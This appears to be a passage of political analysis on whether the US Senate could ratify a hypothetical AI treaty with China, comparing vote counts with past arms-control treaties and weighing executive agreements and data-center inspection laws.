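If every Democrat voted for the treaty, it would pass even with New START's level of Republican support, one in three. With the 53 percent that the Chemical Weapons Convention received, up to 12 Democrats could defect and it would still pass. A treaty that every Democrat supported would fail only if Republican support collapsed as it did in 1999, when 7 percent of Republicans voted for the test ban. The hawks would have to persuade 34 of the 44 Republicans to vote no, and if Trump had signed the treaty, those Republicans would be voting against a president of their own party.

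Democrats are far from certain to unite behind a treaty. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, so some in her party might find a modest treaty too weak. Warren is as firm as any Republican about keeping chips from China and could oppose a treaty that relaxed export controls. Other Democrats might not want to give Trump a success, just as some Republicans in the 1990s did not want to give Bill Clinton one.

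With Democrats controlling the Senate, a Democrat will chair the Foreign Relations Committee, so no Republican will be able to hold up a treaty there as Jesse Helms did. But Democrats could raise obstacles of their own if they distrust the terms. Trump could avoid the two-thirds vote by signing an executive agreement, and he doesn't need the Senate for a dialogue or a hotline. But an agreement that sent Chinese inspectors into private data centers would probably need a new law to give them access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Both houses would have to pass that law, and any company that objected could go to court.
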